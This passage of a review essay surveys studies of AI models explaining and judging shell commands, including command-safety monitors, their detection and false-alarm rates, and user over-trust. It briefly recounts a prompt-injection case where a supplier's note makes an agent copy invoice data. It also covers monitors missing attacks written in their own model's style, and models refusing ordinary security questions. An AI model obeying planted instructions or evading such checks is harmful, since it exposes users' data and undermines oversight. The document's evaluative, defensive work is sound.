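All five models judged the same four malicious scripts to be harmless. Some collected details about the user's account and network, and others changed the dates on files or took screenshots. Legitimate programs also do these things, and fewer security companies had flagged these four than the other malicious scripts. As with `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, a correct explanation required facts that weren't in the text, in this case who had written the script and why.

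*dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023), an older study from an Australian university, suggests that explanations become less complete when the answer depends on what happens as a program runs. The researchers added GPT-3.5-Turbo to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. In ten weeks, students learning the programming language C used it to generate more than 64,000 explanations of their errors. Four reviewers with teaching experience checked 400 of the explanations.

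Half of the 400 concerned compile-time errors, which the compiler finds by reading the code, and half concerned run-time errors, which appear only when the program runs. The reviewers judged the explanations as follows:

| Judgement | Compile-time errors | Run-time errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72% | 39% |
| Free of inaccuracies | 78% | 53% |
| Guidance correct | 93% | 66% |

For compile-time errors, the guidance was correct more often than the explanation was entirely accurate, so some students got a sound fix along with a false statement.

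The comparison with shell commands is loose but useful. The wording of a command is like code that the compiler can read, while its effect on a particular folder is more like run-time behaviour. Taylor and colleagues gave the model the line where the program had stopped and the values it was using, and most of the explanations of run-time errors were still incomplete. A command explainer often has less information and has to predict the effect before the command runs. The percentages are out of date, since the model dates from early 2023, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which explanations were complete, so the difference between the results for compile-time and run-time errors is more informative than either figure.

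Incomplete answers are also common when ordinary users ask about security. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024), five security researchers checked 1,244 answers, 900 from GPT-4 and the rest from Llama 3 and Gemini, against sources such as government guidance and product manuals. They rated 73 per cent of GPT-4's answers fully correct and 68 per cent thorough, but only 415 of the 900 were correct, thorough, relevant and direct. Llama 3 and Gemini answered only questions that GPT-4 had handled imperfectly, so the results can't be used to rank the three models.

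Only 1 per cent of GPT-4's answers were largely wrong, while 26 per cent were partly correct. Mistakes would therefore usually appear among true statements, which makes them harder for a beginner to notice. How-to questions had some of the worst results, with 69 per cent of answers fully correct and 57 per cent thorough. Answers to questions about a specific company, product or platform were also worse than answers to general ones.

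The most common content error was wrong or incomplete on-screen steps, with 169 instances across the three models. Gemini's instructions for Safari, for example, included a "Preferences" menu item that the browser no longer had. Shell commands also vary between versions, but explaining an existing command may be easier than generating menu steps from scratch, because the command limits what the explanation can contain.

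Some of the errors that Prakash and colleagues found have close parallels in commands:

- Llama presented HTTPS and the padlock icon as signs that a website was legitimate. HTTPS encrypts the connection but doesn't make the site trustworthy. An explainer could make the same mistake about a command that downloads a script from an address starting with "https".
- GPT-4 sometimes suggested precautions that were no longer possible, such as downloading antivirus software after disconnecting from the internet. Advice to make a backup would be just as useless after the deletion command had run.
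- Gemini described a genuine alert service from the antivirus company AVG as a scam. This was a false alarm, and an explainer might do the same with an unfamiliar but legitimate installer.
- With its default safety settings, Gemini blocked some ordinary questions, including how to scan a computer for threats. An explainer that refused to discuss a suspicious command would leave the beginner with no explanation of it.

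Prakash and colleagues suggest that users treat an indirect opening as a warning sign. Of GPT-4's 153 indirect answers, 59 per cent had an error in accuracy, thoroughness or relevance, but the study's figures imply that 44 per cent of the direct answers did too. A beginner who trusted an explanation because it was direct would often be trusting a flawed one.

### Newer models and the cases they miss

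Expert checks of newer models are more encouraging, though they cover program code, not shell commands. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) includes a manual review of how Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and a fourth model explained security flaws in 251 pieces of code. Reviewers gave full marks for correctness in 91.2 to 96.8 per cent of cases. They gave a second score for how comprehensive and useful the explanations were. On C code, Gemini 3 Flash's second score fell furthest below its correctness score. GPT-4.1 Mini received zero on both scores for six of the 63 Python examples.

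These scores cover only the flaws that a model reported, because a model that missed a flaw wrote no explanation for the reviewers to mark. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) has the same gap. It scores models' explanations of attacks against a record of what the attackers did. The average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, but only for attacks that the models had correctly identified. Wang and colleagues likewise asked for an explanation only after a model had classified a script as malicious.

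For a beginner, the attacks a model misses matter most, because the model may write a fluent explanation of why the command is harmless. These studies leave such explanations out of their scores, so their results can't show how often a model gives false reassurance. They do suggest that a newer model usually explains a danger well once it has noticed it.

The attack benchmark also used a model to mark the explanations. Two of the researchers rated 30 of the explanations, and the model's marks were on average 0.2 points lower than theirs. This is a reasonable check on whether the model's marks were too high overall, but 30 is a small sample, and an average can hide large disagreements about individual explanations.

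### How the question changes the answer

Deng and colleagues tested whether rewording a question affected the explanation, using variants such as "Can you break down" or "Please describe" followed by the command. GPT-3.5-Turbo's word overlap with the references fell from 61.2 to 45.9 and GPT-4's from 50.3 to 45.3, while RACONTEUR's fell only from 70.4 to 68.5. They attribute the difference to RACONTEUR's training on varied questions.

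Another cause of the drop is at least as plausible. The reference answers were GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to the original questions. The model would tend to produce similar wording when given the same question again, and less similar wording when given a new one. The drop shows that the text changed, but the new explanations could have been just as accurate.

Prakash and colleagues used suggestions from Google searches to write 42 rewordings of 10 security questions, and two researchers judged whether each new answer matched the original. Across the three models, 14 of the 126 new answers (11 per cent) were not similar enough. Repeating a question word for word also gave mostly similar answers. Wang and colleagues found little variation when they ran each PowerShell test three times. Asking the same model again is therefore unlikely to expose an error that it makes consistently.

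Changing what the question asks for can have a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues asked models for only the malicious code they were highly confident about, Llama 3.3 marked 7.3 per cent of the lines instead of 14.7 per cent. The share of scripts that no company flagged after the deletions fell from 13.1 to 7.7 per cent. A beginner who asks for only the main risk, or only what the model is sure of, may likewise get a shorter answer that omits part of the danger.

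Models don't always follow clear instructions. Taylor and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo twice in each request not to write code for the student, but about half of its explanations contained code. Newer models may follow instructions better, but a beginner still can't assume that a model asked to list every risk will list them all.

Casual punctuation in a request can end up in the command a model writes. In one case from *False Friends in the Shell* (2026), a request to remove a temporary folder included an emoticon containing an asterisk. GLM-4.6, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 all included the emoticon in the deletion command, and GLM-4.6 treated it as a pattern, which could match other files. The experiment tested models that propose commands, so it doesn't show that an emoticon would distort an explanation. It is another reason to give the explainer the original request, since the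 stray characters are easier to understand in context.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. A user can hint at the answer they expect by asking "this is safe, right?" or "is this a virus?" Deng and Prakash and their colleagues mostly used neutral rewordings, so their results can't show whether such hints change a verdict. Prakash and colleagues mention sycophantic openings such as "Great question!", but flattering a user is different from confirming a false belief.

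A direct test would pair the same command with a neutral question, a hopeful one and a worried one, then compare the verdicts. It would need harmless commands as well as dangerous ones to reveal false alarms. Until such results exist for commands, a sensible precaution is to ask "What does this command change, and what would you need to know to judge whether it is safe?", which doesn't suggest an answer. Text that the beginner pastes along with the command can also suggest an answer, such as a fraudulent page's claim that the command is a routine security check.

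## Benchmarks of safe and dangerous verdicts

A beginner in a hurry may read only the verdict. Verdicts are easier to test than explanations, because a researcher can label each command safe or dangerous in advance and count how often a model disagrees. Two tests from 2026 did this with hundreds of commands. In the first, seven of nine models caught more than 90 per cent of the harmful commands, but in the second, the setup most like asking a chatbot caught 67 per cent.

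### Nine models and 676 harmful commands

The first test comes from a five-week course project in January 2026. Guido Bergman built aegish, a prototype Linux shell that sends each command to a language model before running it. The model labels the command "allow", "warn" or "block". The user can confirm a command after a warning, but aegish refuses to run a blocked one.

The 676 harmful commands came from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that an intruder can misuse to get around security restrictions. Of the 496 harmless commands, 290 came from a public collection, and a language model wrote the rest.

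For a harmful command, only "block" counted as correct, because an attacker at the keyboard could click past a warning. For a beginner deciding whether to run a command, a warning at least gives them a reason to stop and find out more, so the worst answer is "allow". The table shows warnings and "allow" verdicts on harmful commands separately.

| Model | Detection rate (blocked) | Warned | No usable answer | Allowed outright |
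|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama Primus | 96.4% | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 95.9% | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.7% | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 11 | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 18 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 28 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 88.3% | 25 | 4 | 50 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 78.6% | 128 | 0 | 17 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came seventh on detection but allowed only 2 of the 676 commands (0.3 per cent), as few as the winner. It lost most of its marks for warning instead of blocking, and for 21 empty replies caused by a content filter. GPT-5.1 allowed 32 commands (4.7 per cent) and GPT-5 Nano allowed 50 (7.4 per cent). Foundation-Sec-8B came last because it gave 128 warnings when the expected verdict was a block. It allowed no more commands than Llama Primus, which came second.

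Bergman found it surprising that smaller models outperformed the flagships. This still holds for OpenAI's models after the recount, with GPT-5 Mini allowing 13 harmful commands and GPT-5.1 allowing 32. The order reverses for Anthropic's models, as Haiku 4.5 allowed 16 and Opus 4.6 allowed 2.

The recount has no matching figure for false alarms. The nine models blocked between 0 and 3.2 per cent of the harmless commands, but a warning about a harmless command counted as correct, so the error table leaves those warnings out. A model that warned about everything would score 100 per cent on the harmless commands and never allow a harmful one. Opus 4.6 may have done well partly because it warned readily, which the instructions encouraged by calling for a warning about any plain download.

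Most of the harmless commands that the models blocked were ones that open graphical programs. Sonnet 4.5 blocked the command that starts a Linux file manager on the grounds that a file manager can open a terminal. That objection makes sense within aegish, which can't monitor commands typed into a second shell, but it doesn't apply to a beginner, who has no such monitor.

### Why package installation fooled every model

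The average detection rate across the nine models varied widely with the type of command:

| What the harmful command does | Commands | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connects a shell to someone else's computer | 19 | 100% |
| Waits for someone to connect to a shell | 7 | 98.4% |
| Downloads a file | 29 | 97.3% |
| Reads a file | 207 | 97.3% |
| Opens a new shell | 264 | 93.6% |
| Uploads a file | 32 | 88.6% |
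| Writes to a file | 84 | 87.2% |
| Uses a program to run some other command | 34 | 57.2% |

The models did best on commands whose text makes the danger obvious, such as one that gives a stranger access to a shell. They did worst on commands that use a routine program to run another command indirectly. GPT-5.1 caught only 32.4 per cent of these, although the group had 34 commands, too few to measure one model precisely.

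No model blocked `dpkg -i`, which installs a package from a file on Debian and Ubuntu systems. GTFOBins lists it because a package can contain scripts that run during installation. As with `bash setup.sh`, the filename doesn't show an explainer what the scripts do.

"Fooled" is a harsh word, though. Six of the nine models warned about `dpkg -i`, and only GPT-5.1, Llama Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B allowed it. The instructions in aegish didn't require models to block ordinary installations, and a review after the test found seven installation commands whose "harmful" label the instructions didn't support. Opus 4.6 warned about all seven, while GPT-5.1 allowed six. A warning is probably the right verdict for a beginner who hasn't said where the package came from. Counting warnings as correct for these seven commands would raise a model's detection rate by about one percentage point at most.

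All nine models also failed to block a command that compares an empty folder with the one holding the system's settings. The output could reveal private information to an intruder on a shared server, but on a beginner's own laptop it would appear only on the beginner's screen, so the command could reasonably be labelled safe there.

### AI judges and fixed rules

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested checkers for commands that coding agents propose to run. It used 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous, mostly from two collections of simulated attacks, and 329 were harmless, mostly from NL2Bash.

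The checker most like an AI model a beginner would ask to explain a command was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers told it to act as a security analyst, listed seven kinds of harm and asked for one word, "safe" or "dangerous". They compared this setup with other prompts for the same model, models built for safety checks, and fixed rules that use no AI.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
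|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, given a list of harms | 67.27% | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, general safety instruction | 63.18% | 17.02% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, through NeMo Guardrails | 58.18% | 7.60% |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.55% | 1.22% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.00% | 1.82% |
| Fixed rules: 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% |
| Fixed rules: OpenClaw4Layer | 57.27% | 0.30% |
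| Fixed rules: CARE without a model | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| CARE, with a model for doubtful cases | 75.91% | 0.91% |

The judge missed 72 of the 220 dangerous commands and flagged 37 of the 329 harmless ones. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, missed only 39 dangerous commands but flagged 151 harmless ones, nearly half. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed most of the dangerous commands. Their makers designed them to check the content of text, so a model marketed for safety may judge shell commands poorly.

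The first three rows use the same model with different instructions. The model caught more dangerous commands and raised fewer false alarms when the instructions listed the harms than when it was given the general instruction. A beginner's question, "is this safe?", is closer to the general instruction. It may help to ask about particular harms, such as deleting files or exposing passwords, though this result comes from one model and one list.

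CARE's fixed rules did better than the judge on both measures. They combine 139 known attack patterns with an analysis of which program the command runs and which files it touches. The full version of CARE sends doubtful cases to Qwen3-Coder, but it did so for only 23 of the 549 commands. Qwen3-Coder cleared three harmless file transfers that the rules had stopped.

The main test gave CARE's rules an advantage, however. The researchers had adjusted CARE's settings on other commands from the same pool, and 92 of the 139 patterns came from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that was also the source of the largest group of dangerous commands. A second test used 69 GTFOBins commands whose programs had not been used to write the rules. The published scores imply that CARE's rules caught 41 of these and the Qwen3 judge caught 61. Rules work well on dangers that somebody has already written down, while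 a model can recognise others.

The judge did worse on attacks that its own model had written. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox, where 449 worked. As the judge, Qwen3-Coder let 308 through. CARE's fixed rules alone let through 224, and adding Qwen3-Coder for the doubtful cases raised that to 315, because the model cleared commands that the rules had stopped. The researchers suspect that the writer and the judge share habits of phrasing, which would fit the earlier evidence against asking a model to check a command it proposed. But Llama Guard 3, from a different company, let through 420, so a different model is not always a better check.

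### Why the two tests give different results

No model appears in both tests. Most of the models in the aegish test were commercial, whereas the CARE researchers ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, on their own server.

The two tests also gave the models different instructions. The aegish models received a long list of rules with worked examples, several of which used the same techniques as the GTFOBins commands in the test. That probably raised the scores above what a beginner would get from a short question. The CARE judge got a brief prompt and could reply only "safe" or "dangerous", so it couldn't express doubt with a warning. An explainer might do better if it reasoned through the command before giving a verdict, but neither test asked the models to do this.

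The labels also explain part of the gap. The largest group of dangerous commands in CARE's test, 80 of the 220, reach outside the area where an agent is supposed to work. The judge missed 40 of these, out of 72 misses in total. Its prompt contained only the command, so it had no information about where that area ended. Without this group, its detection rate would have been 77 per cent. The grouping is approximate, and some of these commands would be dangerous on any computer.

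The judge caught 61 of the 69 commands from GTFOBins, the source that aegish also used. That is 88 per cent, which is within the range of the aegish models. The choice of dangerous commands therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

False-alarm rates likewise depend on which harmless commands are tested. The harmless commands in aegish were mostly simple ones such as `ls ~/Documents`, and only about one in ten used a pipe or joined several commands. The Qwen3 judge flagged 11.25 per cent of the harmless commands in CARE's main set. It flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless commands paired with the GTFOBins commands. Those harmless commands came from a pool in which roughly three in ten contained alarming words such as `rm`.

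*Agent MechSuits* (2026) examines such errors in AGrail, a checker that in this case ran on GPT-4o and looked up notes on past risks. Most of AGrail's errors were false alarms. Fifteen were about harmless searches through logs or error messages, and another 15 were about listing or counting files with programs such as `find`, `ls` and `wc`. A chatbot might well give such commands to a beginner who wants to find out what is wrong with a computer.

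A harder test would use pairs of commands that look alike but differ in risk. Notaro, Haeri and colleagues (2024) give several examples in *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures*. `echo 'kill 7890'` only prints text, but ``echo `kill 7890` `` stops a running program, because the shell executes whatever is between backticks.

Some labels are doubtful. Liu and colleagues give `find /tmp -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm` as an example of harmless deletion. As shown earlier, this form can delete the wrong file if a filename contains a space. If an explainer called the command dangerous for that reason, its verdict would count as a false alarm in CARE, even though the warning would be useful to a beginner.

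### What a "safe" verdict is worth

A beginner wants to know how likely a particular verdict is to be wrong. That depends on the *base rate*, the share of dangerous commands among those the beginner asks about, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates.

Suppose beginners submit 10,000 commands to CARE's Qwen3 judge and 1 in 100 is dangerous. The judge flags about 67 of the 100 dangerous commands and passes the other 33. It also flags about 1,114 of the 9,900 harmless commands and passes the other 8,786. So 33 of its 8,819 "safe" verdicts are wrong (about 0.4 per cent), and 1,114 of its 1,181 warnings are false alarms (about 94 per cent).

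If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

- share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong = *b*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))
- share of warnings that are false alarms = (1 − *b*)*f* ÷ ((1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*)

With *d* = 0.6727 and *f* = 0.1125, the results for three base rates are:

| Dangerous commands | "Safe" verdicts that are wrong | Warnings that are false alarms |
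|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 10 in 100 | 4% | 60% |
| 50 in 100 | 27% | 14% |

The error rate in the first row is low mainly because few of the commands are dangerous. If a beginner ran every command without asking, 1 per cent of them would be dangerous, and running only those the judge calls safe reduces that to 0.4 per cent. When half the commands are dangerous, following the judge reduces the rate from 50 to 27 per cent, so more than a quarter of its "safe" verdicts are still wrong.

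Nobody has measured what share of the commands beginners encounter are dangerous. Notaro and colleagues say that dangerous commands are rare in the cloud systems they studied, but professional operators typed those commands. For beginners, the share will depend on where the command comes from. Most commands from a chatbot answering an everyday question are probably harmless, and 1 dangerous command in 100 may be a fair guess. A command that a web page tells visitors to paste to prove they are human is far more likely to be an attack, so a "safe" verdict on it deserves much less trust, even from the same model.

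A better checker improves these figures but does not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for the full version of CARE, also with 1 dangerous command in 100. Out of 10,000 commands, it would catch about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly stop about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its warnings would be false alarms, even though it flags fewer than 1 per cent of harmless commands. About 98 per cent of Granite Guardian's warnings would be false alarms.

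All these calculations assume that the rates are the same whatever the source of the command, which may not be true. The judge's 67 per cent comes from tests on attacks, whereas the dangerous commands that a chatbot suggests are more likely to be mistakes, and the explainer may make the same mistakes.

### Accidents, beginners' questions and newer models

Neither test covers accidental data loss well. When assembling aegish's harmless set, Bergman removed commands such as `rm -rf` and `find` with `-delete` because they could do damage. The harmful set came entirely from GTFOBins, so commands like the swapped `find` were in neither set.

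The Qwen3 judge caught 22 of the 26 destructive commands in CARE's test, or 85 per cent. With so few commands, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 94 per cent. The commands also came from collections of attacks. One deletes everything in the folder where Linux keeps its system logs, and the danger is clear from the folder's name. By contrast, `git clean -fdx` is dangerous only if the project contains something like an ignored `.env` file. RACONTEUR's classification test had the same bias towards attacks.

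Both tests also lack questions from beginners. Specialists wrote all the prompts, and none included a user's account of what they were trying to do, a chatbot's earlier reply, or a question like "this is fine, right?" Neither test scored the reasons behind the verdicts, so a model could get full marks for blocking a command it had misunderstood.

Neither test included the newest flagship models, but a later one used a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) had it approve or block a coding agent's commands. In 102 of the tasks, an ordinary request led the agent to run one of the project's own tools, which deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each of these tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command, but a tool that worked properly.

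The researchers' example is `make clean && make`, a common way to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines whether `clean` deletes just the build folder or the source code and the project's history.

Without any approval step, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The table shows what happened when GPT-5.6 Luna checked the commands with different amounts of information.

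| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same conversation, plus a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These results show that a newer model given more of the conversation prevented more harm, but mainly by flagging commands more readily, whether or not they were dangerous. They aren't detection rates, because the agent could avoid the harm by itself or find another way to cause it after a block. The model made its predictions from the command and the files it referred to, much as it would if a beginner pasted in a script. This almost eliminated the harm but left false alarms unchanged.

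To produce the report of actual effects, Wu and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox and recorded which files it changed. The model read a short summary of this before it decided, and if it blocked the command, the system restored the earlier state. The report is similar to NaSh's effect summary, except that a model reads it before the user accepts anything. When the model saw only the command and the report, without the conversation, harm fell to 1.0 per cent and the model blocked none of the twins.

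On the same tasks, harm still occurred in 62.7 to 94.1 per cent of the dangerous cases with five checkers that relied on text, including CARE and the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code. CARE's figure was 69.6 per cent, hardly better than no check. The researchers built the tasks so that the text would reveal nothing, and they ran each system once per task, so the percentages don't predict how often these checkers fail in ordinary use.

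Few beginners can set up a sandbox that records every change, but if a command has a preview, such as `git clean -ndx`, they can paste the preview's output into the explainer before asking for a verdict.

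## Experiments on how people use AI explanations

A wrong explanation causes harm only if someone acts on it, and how often beginners do so is unknown. No published experiment appears to have tested whether beginners run a shell command after reading a second model's explanation of it. The closest evidence comes from quizzes that people answered with a model's help, simulations in which they approved an AI agent's actions, and a trial of a security chatbot.

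### Counting right and wrong answers separately

People show *appropriate reliance* on a model when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Measuring this requires separate rates for how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because a single agreement rate mixes the two. The rate for wrong answers measures over-trust.

Suppose an explainer calls 100 commands safe and is right about 90 of them. A beginner sees either the verdict alone or the verdict with an explanation. The numbers are invented:

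| What the beginner sees | Harmless commands run | Dangerous commands run | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 63 of 90 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 67 of 100 |
| Verdict with explanation | 81 of 90 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 83 of 100 |

The explanation raises both rates by 20 percentage points. The beginner makes more right decisions, because most of the verdicts were right, but also runs two more of the dangerous commands. The gap between the rates stays at 10 points, so the explanation has made the beginner more willing to run commands but no better at telling which ones to refuse.

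With the explanation, the beginner runs 18 more harmless commands but also 2 more dangerous ones. If running a dangerous command does more than nine times as much harm as going without a harmless one, the beginner is better off with the verdict alone. A command that deletes the only copy of a year's notes would easily do that much harm.

### What quiz experiments found

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions and estimated how likely the model's answer to each was to be right. Some participants got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers had deliberately included questions on which the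 models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right.

On the exam questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant who had read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ranking the answers by the probabilities that the models assigned to them internally was much more accurate, at 75 to 78 per cent, but a chatbot doesn't normally display those probabilities.

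A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. A word-by-word explanation of a command may likewise seem more reliable than a one-line answer when it isn't.

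Wording also strongly affected trust. Participants trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates improved noticeably. A beginner can ask an explainer how sure it is, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which models' stated confidence was less accurate than their internal probabilities.

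The better estimates didn't lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They could sense that something was wrong but didn't know enough to find the correct answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) counted agreement with right and wrong answers separately. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. ChatGPT wrote the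 explanations for both right and wrong answers.

The last column in this table combines the two rates, given that half of Theta's answers were wrong:

| What Theta's response contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
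| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

As in the invented example, the explanation raised agreement with both right answers (by 11 points) and wrong ones (by 4.6 points). Participants rated Theta's justification about equally good whether the answer it explained was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51).

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question after 71 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28 per cent. This could be the most harmful effect for shell commands, because follow-up questions often reveal the working directory or the value of a variable.

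In the table, participants agreed with more of Theta's wrong answers than its right ones, even without an explanation. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more natural. The percentages therefore aren't a guide to how people treat everyday answers. They may be a fair guide to how people treat answers about commands with the same trap, such as the swapped `find` command, which looks as if it deletes only the ".tmp" files.

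Si and colleagues ran an earlier, smaller experiment on fact-checking, with 16 people in each condition. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that a model's explanations led people to rely more on its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conclude from earlier research by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that explanations can increase over-trust unless they make the answer easier to check. Most people will accept what they are told if checking takes an hour of reading, but they may well check if it takes ten seconds.

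An explanation of `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete` could state that the command removes temporary files, but a beginner who can't read the command has no way to check that. The explanation could also suggest a trial run with `-print` in place of `-delete`, which lists the matching files without deleting them. The beginner can then see whether any of their own files are on the list.

Sources had a somewhat similar effect in Kim and colleagues' study. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, by 10 points. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still answered correctly only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links and ignored them. Some of that difference may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

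The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a beginner can't count on because chatbots sometimes invent sources. For a command, the obvious source is the manual page, which can confirm what an option means but not which files the command will affect in a particular folder.

Showing sources without an explanation is not clearly the best design either. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have answered 72 per cent of questions correctly with an explanation, 69 per cent with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. Sources alone are better only when wrong answers are common or harmful, and wrong answers about shell commands can be very harmful.

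Contradictions are another clue that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of the contradictory responses and 83.3 per cent of the consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

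Readers need no special knowledge to notice that 213 is about half of 430. But if an explanation of `find` puts the deletion before the name test and then claims that only ".tmp" files will be deleted, they need some idea of why the order matters to notice the contradiction. Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to have little effect when they are hard to detect.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that over-trust can be reduced by *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that make people think for themselves, such as committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. A beginner can't say in advance what an unfamiliar command does, but they can write down what they want to happen and which files must not change, then compare the explanation with that note. Nobody seems to have tested this version, but it would at least give the beginner something of their own to check the answer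 against.

### Approving an agent's actions

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to the decision to run a command, because participants had to approve or refuse an action an AI agent was about to take. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, but the request doesn't show what the file contains. An explainer given only `bash setup.sh` has much the same problem, because the command doesn't show what the script contains.

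The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Each group of 20 saw a different amount of information:

| What the participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
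| Exact details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People given the most useful information approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those given the short description, and they refused only a few more legitimate ones. Unlike the explanations in the quizzes, the extra information helped people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from having the facts. Rearranging them may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

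Some of the improvement may not carry over to someone approving actions on their own computer, because the first two groups didn't see the rules that the user had set, and real users know what they asked for. Even the best arrangement, which spelled out the consequence, made no difference when the danger came through a chain of several files. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests both with the log and with the consequence spelled out.

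Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased over-trust, but information reduced it in this experiment. The most likely reason is that the information here was always true and contained no verdict, whereas Theta's explanations of wrong answers argued for the wrong conclusion. A second model could give a beginner an accurate account of a command's consequences, which should help them refuse a bad command, or a mistaken one, which could persuade them to run it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the over-trust they want to prevent, and they call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries.

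A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When participants read the usual record of the agent's steps, they missed small but important errors. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

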